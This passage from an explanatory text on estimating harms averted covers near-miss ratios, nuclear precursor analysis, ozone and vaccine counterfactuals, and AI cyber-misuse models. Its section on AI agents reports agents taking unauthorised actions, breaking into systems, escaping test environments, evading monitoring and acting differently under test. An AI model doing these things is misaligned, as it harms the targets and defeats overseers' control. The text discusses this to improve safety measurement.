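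The sample-size calculation also gives a rough estimate of how many people the trial would harm. If the safeguard halves the rate of a harm that affects one person in a million, about 24 of the 47 million people in the unprotected group will suffer a harm that it would have averted. On a service with a billion users, the safeguard would avert about 500 such harms a year. If the harm is a stolen account and the company would otherwise have dropped the safeguard, the trial may well be worth it. Few people would accept 24 avoidable deaths for the same information, and removing protection against an attack that could kill thousands would be indefensible.

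A random launch order is easier to justify if the company can't protect everyone at once. Suppose it has enough human reviewers to cover only a tenth of its users in the first month. The rest have to wait however the company chooses that tenth, and choosing at random lets it learn from the delay without prolonging it.

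## Near misses and accident precursors

Nobody will randomly withhold a safeguard against nuclear meltdowns, and meltdowns are so rare that a before-and-after comparison would usually find none in either period. Safety engineers often count less serious events instead. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a brick that lands next to a worker. If there were a known number of near misses per accident, engineers could use a fall in near misses to calculate how many accidents a response had averted, even if neither period had an accident.

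### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published the best-known ratio of accidents to injuries in 1931. He concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, extended the ratio in 1969 using about 1.75 million accident reports. His version has 600 near misses, 30 cases of property damage and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. Many training courses show these figures in layers as a "safety triangle" or "safety pyramid".

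The triangle combines the claims that the ratio is stable and that minor and major accidents have the same causes. If both were true, a factory that cut its near misses from 300 to 150 would prevent half a major injury on average. A stable ratio alone does not guarantee this. There may be hundreds of scraped bumpers for every death on the road, but preventing scrapes in car parks would save hardly any lives.

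The inference also fails if reporting changes. Suppose a factory has 300 near misses a year and workers report half of them. Managers then remove some hazards, which cuts the true number to 200, and persuade workers to report 90%. Reports rise from 150 to 180 although near misses have fallen by a third. Conversely, a bonus for every month without an incident could halve the reports by discouraging workers from reporting, even if the number of near misses stays the same.

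The causes of near misses can differ greatly from the causes of deaths. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the main causes of accidents of each severity in American mines from 2000 to 2012. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses but 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, made up 0.4% of near misses and 29% of deaths.

To halve their near misses through better roof support alone, the mines would have had to prevent 68% of roof falls. If deaths from roof falls had dropped by the same share, total deaths would have fallen by 6%, compared with the 50% that the triangle implies. Preventing every haulage accident would have cut deaths by 29% and near misses by less than 0.5%. Part of this mismatch comes from the reporting rules, which require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but not a truck that narrowly misses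 a miner.

### A weaker claim that survives

Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore used records from 27,446 American mines to test whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident the next year.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident is associated with 10% higher odds of a fatal accident in the following year.

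| One more of these in the previous year | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The last column adjusts for hours worked at the mine and for the other types of incident. The large difference between the columns is mostly due to confounding by size, since a mine with more workers has more incidents of every kind, including deaths. After adjustment, the effects in the two middle rows are indistinguishable from zero. Near misses still predict deaths slightly, perhaps because about three quarters of them were falls of rock from a roof or wall that could easily have killed someone.

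Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. They seem to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply, and 1.08 to the 25th power exceeds 6.63. The correct figure is therefore about 25 near misses, or about 16 with the adjusted ratios. Such different answers from one dataset are another reason to distrust any fixed ratio.

The study rejects a fixed ratio and says only that if a mine reduces its minor incidents, "a decline of an unknown proportion should be expected" in severe ones. Even this goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the study compared mines with more and fewer incidents and did not test what happens when a mine sets out to reduce them. A regulator can use near-miss counts to decide which mine to inspect, but not to work out how many deaths the inspection averted.

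Many safety researchers now concentrate on hazards with enough energy to kill. *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues) studied 31 construction and utility organisations in North America. Trained assessors visited work sites and looked for hazards of more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an adult falling two metres. They recorded the share of these hazards that had a control that works even if somebody makes a mistake, such as a fall-arrest harness. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the next four months.

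The finding is consistent with the physics, but the evidence is limited. The organisations had 106 serious injuries and deaths in 22 months, so if these were evenly spread, only about 19 fell in the relevant four months. The 95% interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about 6%. The same analysis linked better safety briefings to *more* serious injuries. Bayona and colleagues suggest that organisations with formal briefings may also report injuries more fully. If they are right, differences in reporting can distort even the count of serious injuries.

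### How close a reactor came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a stronger method that does not need a fixed ratio. It started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged a reactor core. A *precursor* is a recorded failure that completes part of a known route to a serious accident. For each one, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage.

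They do this with an *event tree*, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works or fails. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 20. If neither starts, the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of five. Assuming that the failures are independent,

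$$P(\text{core damage}\mid\text{power lost})=0.05\times0.05\times0.2=0.0005.$$

Now suppose power fails while one generator is disassembled for maintenance. The plant depends on the other generator, so the probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which is called the event's *conditional core damage probability*. The calculation treats everything that went wrong as certain and gives everything else its usual chance of failing.

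A fault can be a precursor even if the faulty equipment is never needed. Suppose inspectors find that a plant's backup generator had been broken for three months, during which the outside power never failed. If outside power fails once in 25 years on average, there was about a 1% chance of a failure in those three months. Suppose also that the probability of core damage after a power failure is 0.01 with the generator broken and 0.0005 with it working. The fault then raised the probability of core damage by 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.0005), or about 0.0001.

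The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally sets the threshold for a precursor at a probability of one in a million, and calls an event "significant" at one in a thousand. The highest probability on its list is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables that controlled the safety systems. The most recent significant precursor, with a probability of 0.006, dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have a damaged reactor vessel head, among other faults.

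### Adding up the probabilities

If an event happens n times and has a probability p of leading to core damage each time, the expected number of accidents is np. Adding over all the recorded precursors gives

$$\text{expected accidents}\approx\sum_i p_i.$$

This works only if every route to an accident includes a recorded precursor, and if analysts do not count the same route twice.

Suppose the estimated accident probabilities of the precursors add up to 0.02 in the 500 reactor-years before a reform and 0.002 in the 500 reactor-years after it. The reform then averted 0.018 expected accidents, if the event trees are right and nothing else changed the risk. Counting accidents would have provided almost no evidence of this reduction, because the chance of having none was about 98% even at the old level of risk.

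The two periods have to cover the same number of reactor-years. If the second period had 1,000 reactor-years, the old rate would have produced 0.04 expected accidents, and the reform would have averted 0.038. The result also depends directly on the probabilities in the trees. If they are all ten times too high, the reform in the original example averted only 0.0018 expected accidents.

The reform itself can introduce a less obvious error. For example, if it gives every plant a spare pump, analysts add the pump to their event trees, which lowers the estimated probability that each later precursor would have led to an accident. If the pump would fail in the heat of an accident, this estimate is too low and the analysis overstates the harm averted.

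*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the programme estimated 0.0023 severe core damage accidents per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979, and 0.00016 for 1980 and 1981, when plants were making changes ordered after Three Mile Island. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those rates mean about one accident every four years and one every 60. Yet the number of precursors recorded each year rose from about 15 to 29, partly because more reactors were running. Anyone applying Heinrich's method would have concluded from that rise that safety had got worse.

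The improvement was probably real, but the estimate of its size depends on very few events. On the NRC's current list, the significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.96, excluding Three Mile Island. Those from 1980 and 1981 add up to 0.021, a 13-fold fall in the average yearly total. But Browns Ferry and one event at Rancho Seco in California account for 0.7 of the 0.96, and without them the fall is about 3.5-fold. The programme also began just after the industry's worst accident, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, as with speed cameras.

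Later comparisons are harder because the programme kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events. Sattison advises against using the reports to judge overall trends in risk. The report for 1990 identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts gave no probability, because they found them impractical to assess or lacked the information. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, although the event at the top of its list was a fire. Analysts have to assess those risks separately, often without an exact figure.

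The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. The NRC found no upward trend and takes this as evidence that its oversight remains effective. The lack of a trend is weak evidence, because one or two events can change the total so much. If the risk from the other 72 precursors had doubled, the total would have risen by only 35%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

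### Close approaches over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. National Transportation Safety Board investigators searched earlier flight records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

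These close approaches are better precursors of collisions than roof falls are of haulage deaths, because a collision is a close approach in which the distance shrinks to zero. None of the 85 closest approaches ended in a collision. If each had carried a 10% chance of one, the probability of no collisions would have been about one in 8,000. If each had carried a 1% chance, that probability would have been 43%, even though the expected rate was about one collision every four years. The absence of collisions therefore ruled out an extreme danger, but the risk could still have been unacceptably high.

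People often find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck much more like one whose mission had succeeded than one whose mission had failed. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. They seemed to treat each escape as proof that the system was safe. Unlike hindsight bias, this error distorts decisions before an accident, when there is still time to make changes such as moving a helicopter route.

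When a safeguard stops a failure before it becomes a disaster, the near miss is also evidence that the danger was real. A hypothetical example would be a report that men had tried to force a locked cockpit door.

### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. Some agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Others, working in a simulation, attacked targets outside their assignment.

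A break-in is already a harm, so it is a precursor only to something worse, which the analyst has to specify. Core damage is a specific physical state, but "serious harm from AI" could mean almost anything. Suppose the analyst chooses an agent disabling a hospital's computers for long enough to injure patients. A hypothetical event tree starts with an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks the hospital. The developer's monitoring then misses the attack, the hospital's own defences fail, and its staff fail to restore the computers in time, each with a probability of 0.1. The conditional probability of serious harm, given such an attack, is 0.001.

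This estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An agent skilled enough to evade the monitoring may also be skilled enough to get through the hospital's defences. If every agent that evades the monitoring can also do this, the probability rises to 0.01. The tree also starts with an attack on the hospital, but the agents in the disclosed cases had other targets. Nobody has the data to estimate how often an agent that breaks into one system would go on to attack a hospital.

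In the early nuclear event trees, analysts estimated how often a safeguard fails by comparing its recorded failures with the number of times that tests or real events had called on it. An AI developer can estimate how often its monitoring fails by staging unauthorised actions and counting how many the monitors catch. The result would apply only to those kinds of action and that model, so the developer would have to repeat the test for the next model. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a diesel generator works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

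Analysts can therefore plausibly estimate a conditional probability for a narrow harm inside one company's systems, such as an agent copying confidential files, because staff can test most branches of the event tree. They cannot yet do so credibly for a catastrophe. Sattison writes that a precursor programme needs risk assessment mature enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the potential accident sequences. Nobody can claim that for advanced AI, so analysts would have to fill the event tree with guesses, and the result would present expert opinion as measurement.

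Records of AI failures are much poorer than those of nuclear failures. American nuclear plants must by law report certain failures in a standard format. The NRC has inspectors permanently on site, and the penalties for concealment can be severe. Even so, one of the ten precursors in 2024 came from an inspection finding for which the operator had filed no event report. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories, so they tend to miss failures that a company caught internally. They also rarely record which safeguards worked.

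They also lack a measure of exposure. If developers disclosed 5 unauthorised actions one year and 15 the next, while agents worked ten times as many hours, the disclosed rate per hour would have fallen by 70%. Readers could not tell whether the agents had become safer or the developers less open. Repeated tests avoid part of this problem, because the tester knows how many times the agent ran and can give the next version the same task. But the rate may differ in ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards may not be the same.

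A more useful record would include near misses, how long agents had been running, what they were doing, and which safeguard stopped each unauthorised action. A developer could then see whether a new safeguard stopped more of these actions early, even without a credible probability for what might have followed.

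## Simulating the world without the response

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet (UV) light. Governments agreed to limit these gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later amendments ended most of their production. Researchers use physics and chemistry to calculate what would have happened without the treaty, in a *world-avoided simulation*. They rely on simulation because there is no second ozone layer to serve as a comparison, and comparing conditions before and after the treaty would not help much when most of the predicted damage was still decades away.

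The calculation is a chain. Emissions E change the ozone layer, the ozone layer determines how much UV reaches the ground, and UV causes disease. If c, u and h stand for the rules that govern these steps, then

$$Y(0)=h(u(c(E_0))),\qquad Y(1)=h(u(c(E_1))).$$

E₁ is what people actually emitted, and E₀ is what they would have emitted without the response. Researchers can test the rules by running the chain on E₁ and comparing the results with measurements, but they can't test E₀ this way because those emissions never happened.

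### Ozone and ultraviolet light

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) ran a climate model with detailed ozone chemistry up to 2065, assuming that production of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The severe ozone loss that actually occurs over Antarctica each spring lasted all year in the simulation.

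The chemistry has passed good tests. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2008), the discussion version of the article, also includes a run of the model with realistic emissions. In that run, chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked at 3.4 parts per billion and then fell by 0.8% a year. Satellites measured about 3.6 parts per billion in 2006 and the same rate of decline. A simpler model with different chemistry and physics predicted similar ozone losses without a treaty.

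These measurements cover a much narrower range than the simulation. If each bromine atom is counted as 60 chlorine atoms, the chlorine level in the real atmosphere peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion around 2002, while the simulated level reached 11.5 in 2020 and 29.6 in 2050. In the simulated 2050s, the air high above the tropics became so cold that reactions now seen over Antarctica began there too, and nearly all the ozone at that height disappeared within about six years. Nobody has observed these reactions destroying the ozone over the tropics.

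McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, analyzed ground-level UV measurements from sites between Greenland and the South Pole. Without the treaty, the UV index, which measures how strongly sunlight burns skin, would have risen by about 20% at middle latitudes since the early 1990s. The measured values hardly changed. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, they agreed within measurement error with a simulation that includes the treaty.

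Steady UV would also fit the claim that CFCs were harmless. The evidence against that claim comes mainly from the years before the treaty took effect, when chlorine rose and ozone fell as the chemistry predicts. Good UV measurements began only in the early 1990s, too late to confirm this, so McKenzie and colleagues had to reconstruct the UV increase of the 1980s from ozone data.

### Skin cancer and plants

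Madronich and colleagues (2021) made the best-known estimate of the disease averted, using a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, a United Nations panel's 2020 update, reports their estimate that the treaty is expected to prevent 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. About 98% of these cancers are keratinocyte cancers, which are common and seldom fatal. The other 11 million are melanomas, which account for most of the deaths.

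There is no serious doubt that UV causes skin cancer, but *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* points out that the estimate assumes no change in how much time people spend in the sun, how doctors look for skin cancer, or the mix of skin types in the population. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, the summer UV index at the latitude of Washington passes 30 by 2065, and fair skin burns in about 5 minutes instead of 15. Many people would cover up or stay indoors at midday, so the estimated number of cancers is probably too high. Having to avoid the sun all summer would also be a harm, but a count of cancers doesn't include it. There is also a smaller error in the other direction. The UN panel thinks concern about ozone probably encouraged investment in sunscreen, so people might have been less well protected without the warning.

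Young and colleagues (2021) simulated the damage to plants. They estimate that without the treaty plants would store 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon, which would add 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming, as the 2021 update of *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion* reports. Plants can't avoid the sun as people can, so changes in behaviour matter less here. But no forest has grown under UV as intense as in the simulation, so the estimate can't be checked against observations. *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems* concludes that such UV would probably have exceeded the limits that plants can tolerate, which supports the direction of the estimate but not its size.

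### Three per cent a year

All these estimates depend on an assumption about what emissions would have been without the treaty. The table shows how much the assumed growth rate changes the totals over 91 years, measured in years' worth of 1974 production.

| Annual growth from 1974 | Production in 2065 (1974 = 1) | Total produced by 2020 | Total produced by 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 46 | 91 |
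| 3% | 15 | 97 | 458 |
| 5% | 85 | 169 | 1,675 |

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so total production matters more than production in any one year. With 3% growth, the total passes 91 in about 2018. With no growth, it takes until 2065. In the simulation, ozone falls roughly in proportion to chlorine, so flat production would have destroyed about a sixth of the ozone layer by 2065 instead of two thirds. Even a sixth is probably too high, because this rough calculation ignores the CFCs that break down before then.

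Growth of 3% a year in CFC production looks cautious, since production grew 12–17% a year before 1974 and an earlier simulation used 5–7%. But new industries rarely sustain growth of 12–17%, and people had already begun to cut back on CFCs. Public concern after the 1974 warning led to bans on CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s, and growth slowed. By 1980 production was rising again because of refrigerators and foam.

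McKenzie and colleagues also call 3% modest because these gases increased by 3.7–4% a year in the 1970s and 1980s. If those rates describe the amount in the air, they are a poor guide to growth in production. After production has grown by 15% a year for years, the air holds about seven years' worth of current output. If production then stays flat for a decade, the air holds about 17 years' worth, and the amount is still growing by about 6% a year.

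The baseline also determines which responses get credit for the harm averted. In Newman and colleagues' scenario, nobody gives an early warning about CFCs. The harm averted therefore includes the effects of the spray-can bans and consumers' choices, although people often credit all of it to the treaty. To estimate what the treaty added, researchers would have to start from the mid-1980s, with the bans in place and the public already worried.

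Even that path is uncertain, because producers may have anticipated the treaty. Those who expected a ban had a reason to switch to substitutes early, while those who expected quotas based on past output had a reason to produce more first. If they did either, an analyst who extended the trend from the last few years before 1987 would include their reaction to the treaty in the estimate of what they would have done without it.

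CFCs would still have been dangerous if production had grown by less than 3% a year. Flat production would have added chlorine for decades, and any steady growth would eventually have produced severe ozone losses. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone, but say their simulation covers a wide range of levels. Someone who expects slower growth can look at the ozone loss for an earlier year. The evidence that the response prevented serious damage is strong, but the 67% loss by 2065 is only one scenario.

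### How many deaths did Covid-19 vaccines avert?

People react to an epidemic much faster than CFC producers react to a treaty, so the assumed path matters even more. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries and territories between December 2020 and December 2021. That figure is based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths. When they used excess deaths instead, to include deaths not recorded as Covid-19, they estimated 19.8 million.

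Researchers fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each country, which gave them a transmission rate for each date, defined as the number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. They then ran the model again without vaccines, using the same transmission rates.

Those rates reflect how people lived in a world with vaccines. Some countries relaxed their restrictions in 2021 because so many people were vaccinated, and transmission rose. The counterfactual includes this relaxation but not the vaccines that made it possible. Watson and colleagues say they did not adjust for how governments and the public would have responded without vaccines, because this was too hard to predict.

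Suppose that, in a country of 10 million people, the virus kills 0.5% of the unvaccinated people it infects and 0.05% of the vaccinated. With vaccines, the country reopens, 40% catch the virus and 2,000 die. If it had reopened without vaccines, 80% would have caught it and 40,000 would have died. If it had kept its restrictions until vaccines arrived, only 10% would have caught it and 5,000 would have died. The vaccines averted 38,000 deaths on the first baseline and 3,000 on the second. On the second baseline, much of their benefit is that schools and businesses could open, which a count of deaths leaves out.

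John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated a much lower figure of 2.5 million deaths averted, with a sensitivity range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. Comparing the totals understates the disagreement, because this estimate covers almost four years. Only about 1.1 million of the 2.5 million averted deaths fall before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, which is roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied. For that period the estimates differ by a factor of at least 13.

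Ioannidis's team did not simulate an epidemic. For each age group, they multiplied the number of people vaccinated by three fractions:

$$\text{deaths averted}=\text{people vaccinated}\times\text{share who would have caught the virus}\times\text{fatality rate}\times\text{vaccine effectiveness}.$$

They assumed that without vaccines, 20% of the vaccinated people would have caught the virus before Omicron, which is closer to a world in which people stayed cautious. But different assumptions about caution can't explain the whole gap. If everyone vaccinated would have caught the virus, their total for that period would be five times as high, or about 5.4 million deaths averted. That is still about a third of the higher estimate's 15.5 million deaths averted by protecting the people who received vaccines.

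The multiplication leaves out indirect effects, such as slower spread and less crowded hospitals, which prevented the remaining 4.3 million of the 19.8 million deaths. Most of the rest of the gap must come from the fatality rates, the effectiveness of the vaccines and the ages of the people vaccinated. Ioannidis and colleagues used lower fatality rates, based on antibody surveys, and assumed the vaccines were 75% effective against death before Omicron, to allow for weaker vaccines and fading protection. They argue that the earlier model set both the fatality rates and vaccine effectiveness too high. But they also assumed that the same share of people had been vaccinated before infection in every age group over 30. Most countries vaccinated older people first, and older people were far more likely to die, so this assumption probably makes their estimate too low.

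CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a third study, of 141 countries. Its total is more than twice the 1.1 million figure, although it covers a shorter period. All three studies imply that vaccines averted at least a million deaths by the end of 2021, but they do not establish whether the number was closer to 2 million or 15 million.

The published margins of error don't reflect this disagreement, because each covers only the uncertainty that remains if the chosen death data and the assumed behaviour are correct. The 95% interval around the 19.8 million estimate runs from 19.1 to 20.4 million, and the one around the 14.4 million estimate runs from 13.7 to 15.9 million. The two intervals don't overlap, although they come from the same model.

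### Simulating AI misuse

Simulations like these are trustworthy if the mechanism is known, if researchers have measured its parameters independently of the outcome they want to explain, and if the assumed path without the response is defensible. The ozone simulation largely meets the first two conditions, since laboratories measured the reaction rates, and its assumed path is reasonably defensible for the first few decades. The vaccine models are based on a known mechanism and on vaccine trials, but they lack a convincing account of how people would have behaved without the vaccines.

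Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, such as ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each estimates the expected damage per year from four factors:

$$\text{damage}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}.$$

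They estimated every factor for a baseline with little or no use of AI, and again for attackers using AI with given scores on two tests of hacking skill. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems at the time increased the expected damage.

Like the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, this comparison lacks a third case, in which the AI has a safeguard. The invented numbers below include that case.

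| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 10 | 2% | $50,000 | $1.0 million |
| AI without the safeguard | 150 | 20 | 3% | $50,000 | $4.5 million |
| AI with the safeguard | 150 | 15 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $2.8 million |

AI adds $3.5 million a year in harm, and the safeguard averts $1.7 million of it. A test of the AI's hacking skill can help estimate the second row, but it can't provide the third, which depends on how often the safeguard stops an attacker and what the attacker does next.

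The mechanism is fairly well understood. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and security firms have seen many real attacks. The parameters are much less well supported. The baseline values come from threat reports, past cases and expert review. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the attack models, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the others. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they disagreed more as the hacking tests became harder.

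Multiplying the factors compounds their errors. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the damage estimate could be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four errors go the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They publish them so that experts can see where they disagree, which is a reasonable use for a model at this stage.

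Measuring a parameter independently takes a lot of work. Even the biology trial gave only a very uncertain estimate of how much AI helps novices with one set of laboratory tasks. A complete model of a biological attack would need similar evidence for every other step, including some that nobody could ethically test.

The simulated path without the safeguard is also hard to defend, because people adapt. A criminal whom one chatbot refuses can try another, and companies that expect more attacks may improve their defences, whereas CFCs react with ozone in the same way whatever governments do. Holding behaviour fixed in such a model is the same mistake as assuming in a vaccine model that nobody responds to a growing epidemic.

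A simulation is more credible for a common harm over a short period, such as fraudulent emails written with one company's model over the next three months. The company could estimate the number of attempts from its own records and use controlled tests to measure how much the safeguard reduces their success rate. It could also test the whole simulation as the ozone researchers tested theirs, by running it for a past period with the safeguard in place and comparing the predicted losses with the losses banks and insurers recorded. If the prediction were wrong by a factor of ten, there would be little reason to trust the simulation with the safeguard removed.

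## Asking experts what would have happened

Several numbers in the cyberattack models came from experts because nobody had measured them. Researchers can also skip the model and ask experts directly for the missing outcome. *Expert elicitation* is a formal way of collecting such judgements as numbers, along with the experts' uncertainty. It can give an estimate of Y(0) for almost any response, even one with no comparison group and no well-understood mechanism, though in those cases there is very little to check the estimate against.

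### Collecting the estimates

The procedure starts with an exact description of the alternative world. For example, the question could be how many fires town A would have had this winter if the fire service had issued its warning but the town had not run a heater drive. "Did the heater drive help town A?" is too vague, because one expert may imagine a winter without the drive and another a winter in which nobody knew the heaters were dangerous.

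Each expert first answers privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. Many studies use the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and then say how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies the protocol to AI-assisted attacks, uses these four steps to reduce overconfidence. The experts then see one another's answers, exchange reasons and revise privately. Finally, the analyst combines the revised answers, usually by taking the mean or the median.

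Suppose five experts estimate that town A would have had 12, 18, 20, 22 and 60 fires without the drive. The mean is 26.4 and the median is 20. In the discussion, the expert who said 60 realises that she was counting the whole year and changes her answer to 21. The mean drops to 18.6 and the median stays at 20. Since the town actually had 16 fires, the drive averted an estimated 2.6 fires using the mean, or 4 using the median.

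Discussion can also spread a mistake. If all five experts rely on the same wrong belief about old wiring, they will agree closely and all be wrong.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. The analyst adds test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

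Let N be the number of test questions, s the share of true answers that fell in each band, and p the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is

$$C=P\Big(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\Big),$$

which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least this much. (χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A second score, I, measures how informative the expert is, and it rises as the stated ranges get narrower. The weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C falls below a chosen minimum.

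Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. For the first expert, 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers fall in the four bands, which gives C ≈ 0.62. For the second, 5 fall in each band, so half the answers lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and C ≈ 0.0001. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high because of their narrow ranges, the first expert gets over 2,000 times the weight.

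The counterfactual cannot be a test question, because nobody will ever know the answer. An ornithologist can find out how many black stilts New Zealand had in 2020, but not how many it would have had if conservation had stopped in 1993. Cooke's weights therefore help only if the experts who do well on the test questions are also good at estimating the counterfactual. Test questions about species that actually lost their protection would be more relevant than questions about bird counts in general.

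Researchers have looked for other ways to reward accuracy when the answer will never be known. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, asked forecasters to predict other forecasters' predictions. On questions whose answers later became known, these forecasters were as accurate as people scored against the real outcome, and both groups did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but the method gives forecasters no reason to depart from an error they all share.

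Researchers can answer counterfactual questions about a simulated world by running it again with one thing changed. In *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, describes a programme it ran to improve judgements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Because nobody can re-run real history, the programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) similarly uses a strategy game to test AI forecasters. Skill in a game may not carry over to the real world, where the rules are unknown.

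### Extinctions prevented since 1993

Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, followed most of the steps above. For each species, they asked how likely it would have been to go extinct in the wild by 2020 if all conservation action had stopped in 1993, the year an international convention on biodiversity took effect. This baseline includes the benefits of work done before 1993, so the estimate excludes them.

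The researchers began with every bird and mammal species and looked for those that had fewer than 250 mature individuals at some point since 1993, faced a continuing threat and had received some conservation work. After specialists reviewed the list, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained. The researchers assumed that conservation had prevented no extinctions among the species they excluded. A panel of 28 people assessed the birds and 26 assessed the mammals. The panelists gave anonymous estimates, discussed each species in conference calls and then revised their estimates. The researchers used the median estimate for each species.

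| | Birds | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as extinct in the wild, with survivors in captivity | 6 | 3 |
| Median probability of extinction at least 90% | 15 | 4 |
| Median probability between 50% and 90% | 11 | 9 |
| Extinctions prevented | 21–32 | 7–16 |

Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species went extinct or probably did. Without conservation, the number would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as high.

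The ranges in the last row come from two ways of counting and are not confidence intervals. The lower figure counts only species with at least a 90% chance of extinction, and the higher one counts every species above 50% as a whole extinction. Ten species with a 60% chance each would add nothing to the lower figure and ten to the higher one, although the expected number of extinctions is six. Adding up the probabilities avoids this problem and gives 32.9 birds and 15.9 mammals. The total of 48.8, the panel's central estimate, is slightly above the published range of 28 to 48.

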